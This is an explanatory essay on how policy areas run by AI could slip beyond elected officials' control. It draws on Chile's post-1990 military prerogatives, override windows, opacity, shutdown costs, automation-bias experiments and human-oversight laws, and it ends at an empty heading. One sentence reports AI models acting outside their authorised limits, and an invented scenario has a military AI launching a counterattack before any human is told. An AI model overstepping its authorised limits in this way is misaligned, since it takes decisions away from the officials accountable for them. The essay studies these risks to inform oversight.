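# Policy Areas Most Likely to Become De Facto Reserved to AI Systems

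## What is a reserved domain, and how did armed forces keep theirs?

A reserved domain is a policy area that elected officials formally govern, or ought to govern, but cannot in practice decide. Political scientists took up the idea around 1990 to describe new democracies, many of them in Latin America, where generals had handed the government to elected civilians but kept control of the defence budget, officers' careers, and the treatment of crimes soldiers had committed while in power. Areas where AI systems make the routine decisions may also become reserved domains if the systems act too fast for officials to intervene, are too hard to understand, or have become too disruptive to switch off. This could happen without any legislature granting them that position. The military cases make it easier to judge whether and where it could happen.

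The usual definition of a reserved domain comes from the sociologist J. Samuel Valenzuela's *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (1990), a working paper that became a book chapter in 1992. Valenzuela asked when a country that has left dictatorship counts as a full democracy, and he looked for arrangements that undermine elected government from within. Some distort or bypass the vote, such as electoral rules that deliberately shrink one side's representation, or a standing possibility of a coup. Tutelary powers and reserved domains leave the vote intact but limit what the winners can do.

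Tutelary power, or tutelage, is broad supervision with vague limits. Chile's 1980 constitution made the armed forces guarantors of the country's institutional order but did not specify how they were to exercise that role. A tutelary body can object to almost anything a government does, unlike courts and auditors, which check compliance with particular laws. A reserved domain is narrower because it removes only specific areas of policy from elected officials' control. In Valenzuela's account, the officials want to control these areas, but "veiled or explicit menaces of a return to authoritarian rule" stop them.

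He argued that monarchs, judges, senior civil servants and owners of capital can impose a reserved domain just as soldiers can, provided that voters cannot dismiss them and that they have enough access to state power to make a threat credible. He also warned that years of elected governments without a crisis may not mean that democracy is healthy, because their leaders may simply be avoiding a challenge to whoever holds the real power. A reserved domain may therefore go unnoticed until someone tries to make a decision within it.

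### Measuring the power of officers

Alfred Stepan's *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988), a study of Brazil and its southern neighbours, made "cannot in practice decide" easier to assess by dividing military power into eleven prerogatives and describing what a low and a high grade look like for each. Ormsby's *Chile* (1998), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, applied the list to Chile at two dates. He graded a prerogative as moderate where officers and civilians both had influence. For 1988, when the military was still in government, he graded all eleven as high. The last column gives his grades for ten years later.

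| Prerogative | Low when | High when | Chile, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional role in politics | Soldiers act only on civilian orders, within the law | The military is responsible for internal order and decides how to keep it | High |
| Relationship to the chief executive | The president is commander in chief | Uniformed commanders have actual control | Moderate |
| Coordination of defence | A cabinet-level official coordinates, with civilian staff | Service chiefs coordinate, with weak supervision | Moderate |
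| Serving officers in the cabinet | Generally none | Officers may be ministers | High |
| Role of the legislature | Members monitor budgets, forces and weapons | Members only approve or reject the budget | High |
| Senior civil servants and appointees | Informed civilians help to design policy | Officers fill almost all top posts | Moderate |
| Intelligence | Civilians command and review the agencies | Generals run them without independent review | Moderate |
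| Police | A non-military ministry has control | The military has command | Moderate |
| Promotions | The executive chooses freely for major posts | The services' lists tightly constrain the choice | High |
| State enterprises | Officers head them only exceptionally | Officers control the key ones | Moderate |
| Legal system | Military courts handle only internal discipline | Military courts reach far into civil life | Moderate |

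The grades are useful but less exact than a table makes them look. Ormsby lowered the second prerogative to moderate largely because General Augusto Pinochet had retired, even though the president still could not dismiss a service chief. He also graded state enterprises as high in 1988 while noting that the regime had left the economy to civilian economists, so that grade records a power that officers mostly chose not to use.

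A second scale shows how much the ratings depend on the grader. Pion-Berlin (1992), in *Military Autonomy and Emerging Democracies in South America*, graded twelve issues in five countries as low, medium or high. He rated Chilean officers' autonomy over senior appointments medium, whereas Ormsby later rated their autonomy over promotions high, although the law had not tightened in between. They valued the same kind of rule differently. By Pion-Berlin's criteria, a president who can pick from several names has gained some control, but by Stepan's the gain is small if the president must choose from the services' list. Such scales can rank countries and show a trend, but they cannot settle a close case.

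Pion-Berlin's more lasting finding is that officers in the five countries kept firm control of training, doctrine and junior promotions, the core of their profession, but lost influence over troop numbers, budgets and the organisation of ministries. How they had left office also mattered. Argentina's junta had governed badly and lost a war, and its elected successors cut defence spending by 40 per cent between 1983 and 1986. Brazil's generals had managed their own exit, and their budget kept growing modestly.

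### Chile after 1990

Chile is the best case to work through because so much of the arrangement was written down. Pinochet took power in a coup in September 1973, lost a plebiscite on his continued rule in 1988, and handed over power in March 1990 to an elected president, Patricio Aylwin. Aylwin governed under the regime's 1980 constitution.

President Aylwin could not choose his own army commander. Pinochet kept that post and refused when Aylwin asked him to resign. Aylwin also could not replace the heads of the navy, the air force and the national police, and a law that Pinochet signed twelve days before the handover barred the president from ordering any officer into retirement. The defence budget could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms. The armed forces also received an automatic income from copper sales, with an annual minimum that Ormsby puts at 180 million dollars. Valenzuela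 adds that elected officials had no control over what the military bought, what its academies taught or how it ran its intelligence work. A 1978 amnesty shielded officers from prosecution for human rights abuses.

These limits had gaps. The president could veto promotions, so the Los Angeles Times (1993) slightly overstated the matter when it reported that he had no authority to promote or remove officers. According to GlobalSecurity.org's profile *Patricio Aylwin Azócar*, Aylwin used the threat of a veto in late 1993 to influence when Pinochet would step down. The budget floor also mattered less as the economy grew. By Ormsby's figures, the military's share of government spending fell from 11.34 per cent in 1989 to 8.65 per cent in 1995, even though the guarantee did not change.

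The outgoing regime had arranged the Senate to prevent Aylwin's majority from changing the law. Nine of the 47 senators had been appointed before the handover. Each electoral district elected two members, and the leading list took both seats only if it won twice the votes of the runner-up. The main right-wing alliance won 42 per cent of the contested Senate seats with about a third of the vote, and the appointees gave it a majority. Constitutional change required at least a three-fifths majority. Aylwin proposed to restore the president's power over commanders and to restructure the National Security Council, where officers held half the seats, but Congress did not pass the bills. His successor, Eduardo Frei, tried again in 1995 and failed.

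The army backed the rules with shows of force. In December 1990 army units across almost the whole country confined themselves to barracks on alert. On 28 May 1993, as El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Los cheques del hijo de Pinochet y el episodio del "Boinazo"* (2016) recounts, armed commandos in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. A newspaper had just announced the reopening of a case about army cheques made out to Pinochet's son, and the army wanted to keep the case closed. A University of Chile thesis, *Gobierno de Patricio Aylwin y las Fuerzas Armadas*, traces both episodes mainly to that inquiry. The presidency ministry's more guarded report of June 1993, *La "Manifestación" del Ejército*, treated the show of force as a way for the army to convey its unease over recent events.

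In Valenzuela's earlier account, such confrontations have an overt issue, here some cheques, and an underlying one, which is who gets to decide such issues from then on. That question was often settled without troops. In 1995 Frei asked for the resignation of the head of the national police, General Rodolfo Stange, who was under investigation for allegedly concealing a murder. Stange declined, as the constitution allowed. That year the Supreme Court convicted the former secret police chief, Manuel Contreras, of ordering a political assassination in Washington. He went to prison only after the government had conceded a pay rise and proposed a law to close some 600 remaining court cases.

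Scholars disagreed at the time about how much all this mattered. Weeks (2000) disputed colleagues' claims that the military was no longer so important, and argued from interviews with officials and officers that the armed forces could still pressure the government into changing policy. The bargaining over Contreras fits his view better than theirs, but the failed bills of 1990–95 are weaker evidence for it because conservative senators had their own reasons for voting as they did.

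The arrangement ended when government and opposition agreed on the outline of a reform in the Senate in October 2004, as MercoPress reported in *"Historic" agreement for reforming Chilean constitution* (2004). Congress passed the reform in August 2005. It became Law 20.050, which Cumplido Cereceda, in *Reforma constitucional en Chile*, regards as the completion of a process that began with the plebiscite of 1988. MercoPress' *Chilean Congress ends with military tutelage* (2005) lists the main changes. The president could now remove the commanders of all three services and of the police. The National Security Council became an advisory body that met when the president called it. From March 2006 the Senate would have no appointed or lifelong members. The two-seat electoral system did not change.

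Valenzuela held that no reserved domain could last without the threat of a coup behind it. Chile only partly supports this. The show of force in 1993 mattered, but much of the domain's day-to-day protection came from ordinary votes in a skewed Senate, and the domain ended when conservative politicians stopped defending it as Pinochet's reputation declined. The law and the threat of force each made it harder for the president to pursue an otherwise legitimate decision, and that difficulty took fifteen years to ease.

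### Why an independent central bank is different

Many democracies deliberately keep elected officials out of certain decisions. Valenzuela's example is the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates without instructions from the president or Congress. He calls this policy insulation and distinguishes it from a reserved domain by its origin, since political leaders with a mandate to negotiate agreed to it without being forced to. An insulated agency is one that elected officials have lawfully made independent and can lawfully bring back under their control.

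Yet he also lists a central bank among Chile's reserved domains. The departing regime created an autonomous bank with control over monetary, credit and exchange policy, and appointed its first board to long terms. Some board members were sympathetic to the opposition, which observers considered a major concession, but the incoming government had not designed the bank and lacked the votes to redesign it. One central bank can therefore be a reserved domain while another with similar powers is not, and an organisation chart will not show the difference.

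Valenzuela's condition needs a second one: elected officials must be able to reverse the arrangement without consequences they would find unacceptable. An arrangement's origin alone does not quite settle whether it is a reserved domain. Aylwin's coalition accepted the 1980 constitution to end the dictatorship, so in a thin sense it had agreed to all of its terms. And an arrangement that officials choose freely can become harder to leave each year as others come to depend on it. Congress created the Federal Reserve by statute and can amend that statute. Doing so might unsettle markets, which is a real harm, but a determined majority could decide to accept it. Which consequences are acceptable is a matter of degree, and this accounts for much of the difficulty in later cases.

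### From officers to AI systems

An AI-run function is a task of government or critical infrastructure whose routine decisions AI systems make or effectively settle. Suppose a tax authority uses an AI system to catch fraudulent refund claims. If the system can only propose freezing a refund, and the refund goes out unless an official approves the freeze, there is a human in the loop. If the system freezes refunds by itself while an official watches and can stop it, the human is on the loop, and a refund stays frozen when the official does nothing.

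Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance for a system to act whenever stated conditions are met. For example, the head of the tax authority might sign an order allowing the system to freeze any refund above a certain sum that goes to a newly opened account. The human decision is then limited to the wording of the conditions, which someone wrote before knowing any of the cases.

All of these arrangements begin as insulated agencies do. Officials choose them, usually for good reasons, and can formally withdraw them at any time. Chile's generals needed a constitution, a packed Senate and occasional deployments of commandos to make it too risky for a president to act against them. An AI-run function might become just as hard to take back through use alone, as the staff who once did the work leave and other services come to rely on its speed. A minister would still have every legal power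 to take the function back, but might find that doing so would cause more damage than any government could accept.

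## How could running a function give AI systems a veto that no law grants?

A practical veto is the power to make a decision fail, or make it too damaging to carry out, without the legal right to forbid it. Chile's generals held one partly by threatening force. An AI system that runs a public function could block decisions without threatening anyone or having aims of its own. The three possible causes of such a veto are speed, opacity and dependence. Each can occur without the others, and each stops giving the system a veto under different conditions.

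### Speed

The override window is the time between learning of a decision and the moment when it can no longer be changed. The duty officer who first learns of a decision rarely has the authority to overrule it, so passing the news upwards uses up part of the window. Suppose the window is ten minutes. If the message takes four minutes to reach the minister, who needs five to understand it and three to decide, the answer comes two minutes too late to change the decision, whatever legal powers the minister has.

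*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), a lecture by an American law professor, gives an invented example in which no human has time to intervene. At 3.47 a.m. a foreign military AI probes the control systems of the electricity grid on the US east coast. A US military system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and calculates a 99.7 per cent probability that it is preparation for an attack. In under a second, the system rules out monitoring and blocking as inadequate and launches malware against the foreign military under a pre-authorisation. Three minutes after the probe, the foreign military's air defences are offline. An officer learns of the completed operation at 3.51, and the president is told at breakfast.

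The example shows how the cause works, but it is not evidence that any government has granted such a permission. It also combines blocking the intrusion with launching the counterattack, which could be separate decisions. The block had to be fast, but the counterattack probably didn't, and even a temporary block might have lasted long enough to wake the president. Speed removes officials from a decision only if waiting is harmful and the effects are hard to undo. A tax authority's system may freeze a refund in a millisecond, but an official can release the money a week later, so the taxpayer suffers a delay and the authority keeps control.

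Volume can have the same effect as speed. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, point out that a caseworker handles hundreds of decisions while an AI system can process millions, and that appeals and audits developed to suit the caseworker's pace. At ten minutes each, reviewing a million decisions would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly a hundred people. An agency could hire them, but that would defeat the purpose if it bought the system to save on staff. It could instead review a random sample, which would reveal a pattern of bad decisions but would not help most of the people affected.

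### Opacity

More time does little to help an official who cannot tell whether the system is wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that human caseworkers are often opaque too, since they may act on intuition and write nothing down. But a court can cross-examine a caseworker to probe whether the stated reasons were the real ones. An AI model can also give reasons for its answer, but there is growing evidence that these may not match the computation that produced the answer. Trade secrets and contracts may also keep investigators from examining the model.

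A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how this leads officials to defer. Let q be the probability, in the official's judgement, that the system is wrong. Let L1 be the loss from wrongly overriding it and L2 the loss from wrongly following it. Officials may also expect more blame for a mistake they made against the system's advice than for one they made by following it, so let b be the factor by which that blame inflates L1. Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × b × L1, and following has an expected cost of q × L2. The official overrides only when following looks costlier, which means when

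q > bL1 / (bL1 + L2).

If the two losses are equal and there is no extra blame (b = 1), the threshold is 0.5, and the official overrides the system whenever it is more likely wrong than right. With b = 4, the threshold rises to 0.8, so an official who is 70 per cent sure that the system is wrong will still follow it.

Opacity matters because an official needs strong evidence to reach the threshold, and one who cannot inspect the system's evidence will rarely have it. Suppose the system errs in one case in twenty. Before looking at a particular case, the official should put the odds of an error at 1 to 19. A threshold of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the official needs evidence that is 76 times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right. Without the extra blame, evidence 19 times as likely would be enough. If the system errs only once in a hundred cases, the required ratio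 rises from 76 to 396. Much of this deference is sensible, since a system with a good record deserves some trust. But a better record also makes it harder for an official to act on a well-founded doubt.

The value of 4 is arbitrary. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) supports the idea behind b by contrasting two workplaces that use the same system. In one, staff can question its recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations are default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. The second arrangement plausibly raises b, but nobody has measured b in that setting. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have led people to reject it, measure how far people defer but not how much blame a particular ministry would assign. b can also fall below 1. After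 a public scandal about an automated system, following it may be the riskier choice for a career, and an elected politician might gain votes by overruling an unpopular machine. With b = 0.5 and equal losses, the threshold drops to a third.

People can also come to defer without fearing blame. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that when approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, it becomes rational to depend on whoever prepares the draft. His main examples come from imperial China. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy allowed, so they gave the job to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. An AI system that ranks and summarises documents for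 a minister is in a similar position, even if the minister signs every decision.

Niu also finds, in data from many countries for 2016–2024, that states with more administrative capacity and digitisation have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. He reads this as consistent with capable administrations absorbing failures before the public sees them. The support is weak, because a count of public incidents cannot show whether these administrations absorb more failures or just have fewer.

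Officials can sometimes judge a system without seeing inside it. A tax authority, for example, can investigate a random sample of frozen refunds and count how many were honest claims. This works where cases are frequent and the truth eventually comes out. It works much less well for rare events, and worst where acting on the output destroys the evidence. If a system blocks a suspected attack, nobody may ever learn whether an attack was coming. In practice, officials need something close to the standard that *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets for research teams, where an approval is meaningful only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks and actually override the recommendation.

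### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the use of AI in national security a "double black box." As she explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, users and even programmers generally cannot follow how an AI system reached a recommendation, and classification hides both the system and the decision from most of the people who are supposed to check them.

The two boxes, government secrecy and the AI model itself, do not affect all elected officials equally. A president can get past the secrecy but cannot see how the model works. Legislators may be unable to do either, because they depend on the executive for information. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel's (2025) review of Deeks's 2025 book, describes the practical consequences. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially when a contractor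 trained it. Members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or whether an intelligence report relied on AI, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

Deeks suggests that Congress adapt the rules it already uses for covert action and the use of military force, which require the executive to report particular operations. Patel doubts that these rules would transfer easily, because they apply to separate, identifiable actions. A system that supports battlefield command may run all day, and Congress would have to decide which of its outputs should be reported. She also doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to use the reports.

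The outer box is well established. US agencies classify extensively, courts largely defer to the executive on these matters, and the Defense Department already uses AI to search drone footage for possible targets. It is reasonable to infer from these facts that AI will make oversight markedly worse, but neither author bases that inference on a documented case in which a committee tried to overrule a system and failed because its members could not understand the system. Patel notes, however, that the book describes two occasions when public pressure led agencies to change their plans for AI, so secrecy has not always protected a system from outsiders.

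### Dependence

An official with enough time and a convincing case may still be unable to act, because withdrawing the system would do more harm than letting the disputed decision stand. That harm is roughly the daily loss while the function is down or impaired, multiplied by the number of days until the fallback capacity (the people, skills and equipment that can take over) is running.

The cost of switching off an AI system depends on how long staff need to take over its work. Suppose that switching off the invented tax authority's refund system would cost 20 million dollars a day in late payments and undetected fraud, and that recalling and retraining staff would take 30 days, for a total of 600 million dollars. A minister who objects to a rule that wrongly freezes 150 million dollars of refunds a year would probably leave the system running. If staff could take over from the same system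 in three days, switching it off would cost 60 million dollars and pay for itself within the year.

That period can lengthen without anyone deciding it should. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment: once people expect a task to be automated, employers stop training workers for it and workers stop learning it, even before a machine can do it. If the tax authority took 120 days to recover instead of 30, the shutdown would cost 2.4 billion dollars. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues more broadly that as AI becomes part of the basic functions of government, withdrawing it becomes increasingly difficult, in autocracies as well as democracies. He argues from legal theory and does not measure what withdrawal would cost anywhere.

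The calculation leaves out that the disputed rule does harm every year, while the shutdown happens only once, which could weaken the veto. Over five years the wrongly frozen refunds come to 750 million dollars, more than the 600 million that withdrawal would cost. A patient government should therefore switch the system off, provided that its staff would then do the job about as well. But the losses would come in the first month and the benefits over several years, perhaps under another government, so dependence on the system deters politicians facing an election more than it would deter someone comparing only the long-term totals.

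A government might also replace the system with another rather than return to human staff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify three points where others can cut off a state's access to advanced AI: the supply of chips, the cloud companies that run the models, and the developers who control access to them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a state avoid relying on the cloud companies and the developers, but it still depends on the supply of chips. Public bodies also tend to stay with suppliers that offer support and contractual guarantees.

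The simplest way around such a veto is to change the objectionable rule and leave the rest of the system running. If the tax authority can do this in an afternoon, the cost of a shutdown hardly matters. If only the supplier can do it and the supplier refuses, the minister can only threaten to withdraw, and neither side believes that threat when withdrawal costs 600 million dollars. High shutdown costs therefore weaken officials even in small disputes where no one has proposed a shutdown.

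### A state that needs fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea of dependence from single functions to the whole state, arguing that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and laws take effect only through officials who use their own judgement. States therefore have reasons besides elections to educate people and avoid enraging them. If AI systems came to produce most taxable wealth, keep order and administer the law, those reasons would weaken. Elections might continue, but voters would have less to withhold if a government ignored them.

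Governments would make this change themselves, gradually. A state that keeps humans in its defence and administration may fall behind rivals that replace them with AI. AI systems could also make public services cheaper and more consistent, and unlike human officials they do not take bribes or build personal followings. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, politicians formally decide but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In absolute disempowerment, the state no longer serves human interests, and people struggle to keep basic freedoms.

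The historical part of the argument has some support. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of broad taxation, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research that consistently finds weaker democratic accountability in such states. The rest of the argument is conjecture, because it requires AI to replace enough workers, soldiers and officials, governments to respond to the new revenue as oil states responded to theirs, and citizens to fail to reverse the process while they still can.

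Jedlička (2026) attacks this last step in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that the feedback in such scenarios only ever reinforces the danger, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies provoked conflict and organised resistance, and he expects AI to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by arguing that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence both the state and public opinion. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't justify leaving resistance out of the scenario. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that dependence on AI does not necessarily end in disempowerment and that the existential danger comes when people permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement.

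Chile also complicates the argument, because the government's need for human soldiers there gave the generals a veto instead of keeping the government responsive to voters. An army of machines would have no officers to mount a show of force. Rozenshtein fears the opposite of a reserved domain. He expects that a president could train an AI model on his own speeches and decisions and use it to check every memo in the executive branch, giving one elected official far more control over the bureaucracy than any has had before.

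The same technology can produce either outcome, and much depends on who configures it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the likelihood that others will obey it. Human organisations persistently open a gap between the two. According to the paper, AI agents have no such tendency of their own, and the gap moves to whoever designs and configures them. That claim about agents is too strong, given that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported models acting outside their authorised limits in 2026. But configuration still matters, because an official who cannot influence how a system is set up can do little except accept its output or contest it case by case.

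Much less has to happen for a domain to become reserved than Kulveit and colleagues describe in their full argument. A government could lose the ability to decide one matter, such as how its networks respond to an attack, while its citizens still paid taxes and served in the army.

### Four tests

Whether that has happened in a policy area depends on the answers to four questions about the elected officials responsible for it and the people who act on their instructions.

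| Test | Question | Officials fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can they act in time? | Hearing of a decision, understanding it and responding takes longer than the override window |
| Judgement | Can they judge the output? | They cannot obtain evidence strong enough to justify overriding it |
| Fallback | Can they run the function without the system? | The shutdown cost exceeds what the disputed decision is worth |
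| Rules | Can they set and change its rules in advance? | Someone else in effect fixes the rules, or officials cannot tell what a change would do |

The time, judgement and fallback tests follow directly from speed, opacity and dependence. Those three causes mostly describe what an official faces once a system is running. Officials can also make decisions beforehand, so there is a rules test as well.

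An official who passes the rules test may not need to pass the time test. No driver has time to decide whether an airbag should inflate, but engineers and regulators had time to consider the question and can change the answer for the next model. Similarly, a government is still making policy if it sets the conditions under which a system may act and revises them when it dislikes the results, even if it takes no part in any single action. In Rozenshtein's example, it matters a great deal whether the president had read and approved the permission to counterattack, or had inherited it from a predecessor and never heard of it.

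However, writing the conditions is not always enough. Suppose a minister permits a counterattack only when the probability of a hostile operation exceeds 99 per cent. The system estimates that probability, and if it is badly overconfident, the rule will allow far more attacks than the minister intended. People may not notice this from reading the rule. Officials therefore need to be able to judge how a rule works in practice, for instance by running it on past or simulated cases. Opacity is still a problem here, but a milder one, because officials can spend months on this check instead of minutes.

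Suppliers can also settle rules that officials believe they control. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that developers write documents defining what their models may do and which requests they should refuse, and that a government buying a model acquires these choices too. Customers can often adjust the defaults, so suppliers have the most influence where a public body lacks the skill or mandate to do so. A minister lacks full control of a rule if changing it requires the cooperation of a supplier the minister cannot manage without.

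Some failures matter more than others, so the tests should not simply be added up. Failing the time test alone is weak evidence of a reserved domain, since good rules can make up for it. Failing the judgement test is more serious because it affects the rules as well as individual decisions. Failing both the rules and fallback tests is the worst combination, because officials can then neither change what the system does nor stop using it. Each answer is also a matter of degree, as Stepan's grades for military power were, and may differ between a president, a minister and a legislature.

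The best evidence of whether such a veto exists is a real dispute in which an official ordered a change and either got it or did not. Where there has never been a dispute, Valenzuela's warning about quiet years applies, since ministers may be content with the system or may have learned not to ask for changes.

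## Does a human approval step keep people in charge?

Governments that adopt AI systems often promise that a person will approve every important decision. Such approval guards against the system's mistakes only if that person can tell good advice from bad and decides accordingly. People may accept a machine's advice too readily (automation bias) or reject it despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

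### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to do a simplified military task, deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described either source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

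Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate rose and then fell as participants' background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

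The curve fits their theory but is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right, so the rate of changed answers measures how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. Few participants were at the top of the scale, where scores were close to 0.9, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. The most persuasive adviser was the well-tested human analyst, so some of this deference was to advice in general rather than to machines. Skill had a clearer effect. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer on the algorithm's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

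Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, but being told this hardly affected the civilians.

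Military training may explain the gap, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and decision-making. But the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, while the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The statistical adjustment accounts for the difference in skill but not for the differences in year and country.

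Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. Their trial counts cast doubt on this. They write that they selected trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but they count 516, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier trials that should have included algorithmic advice (236 cadets doing five rounds each, with advice in four of the nine conditions). Only about half of those should have involved a contradiction. The figures therefore seem to include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the algorithm agreed, which is not aversion. The same counting makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because it includes people who had already made the mistake the algorithm recommended and so could not be misled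 by it.

Both errors have had serious consequences in the field. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Crews' habit of defaulting to automated settings contributed to two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003.

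Neither experiment tested what happens when a system misses something and gives no warning. That matters most for a human on the loop, who may have nothing to react to until it is too late.

### Skills after working with AI

An approver has to stay good enough at the work to notice mistakes, and people need the same skill to take over if the system is withdrawn. Colonoscopy offers a way to test whether people keep this skill. An endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious tissue on the screen, and a clinic can easily switch it off.

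*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, no better than before its introduction.

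Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the system become less focused without it. They point to an earlier experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking the screen. But their own study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients to them. Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The study has no record of how long they spent searching, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission. She also thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the statistical adjustments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of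 deskilling.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a related but less established measure.

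| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group performed measurably better or worse than before.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the system is removed. That would be encouraging for fallback capacity, but their figures are averages over the whole period after removal and could hide an early drop. In a power station or a military headquarters, the first days without the system could matter most. The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real decline, because the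 margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. All the doctors in both studies had worked without AI before they had it, so the results cannot show how well people would cope if they had learned the job with AI from the start, which is more likely after a decade of automation.

### Oversight as a legal requirement

Many laws assume that a human reviewer will catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other official documents that call for such review. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, but an agency can get around that restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term precisely.

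Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. He adds that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools and let them blame junior staff when something goes wrong. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, acknowledged that a tool for predicting reoffending was imperfect but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing because they could exercise discretion. The agency behind a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, likewise cited its workers' willingness to use their own judgement as a reason to expect few harmful effects.

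His evidence on individual decisions includes both kinds of error. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. However, an evaluation in Allegheny County found that staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

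The police were letting the system decide, but the judges were still making their own decisions, perhaps badly, and nothing about the algorithm prevented this. Green's evidence is therefore stronger on whether oversight improves decisions than on whether algorithms have taken control of them. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is plausible, because courts and agencies readily cite human discretion to defend the tools. It is harder to establish whether they would have abandoned the tools without that defence.

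Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the proposed human review works. They would then have to make both public and pass a democratic review before using the algorithm. This moves the main check from individual cases to the decision to adopt the system, when officials have more time and can still refuse without disrupting anything.

### Explanations and second opinions

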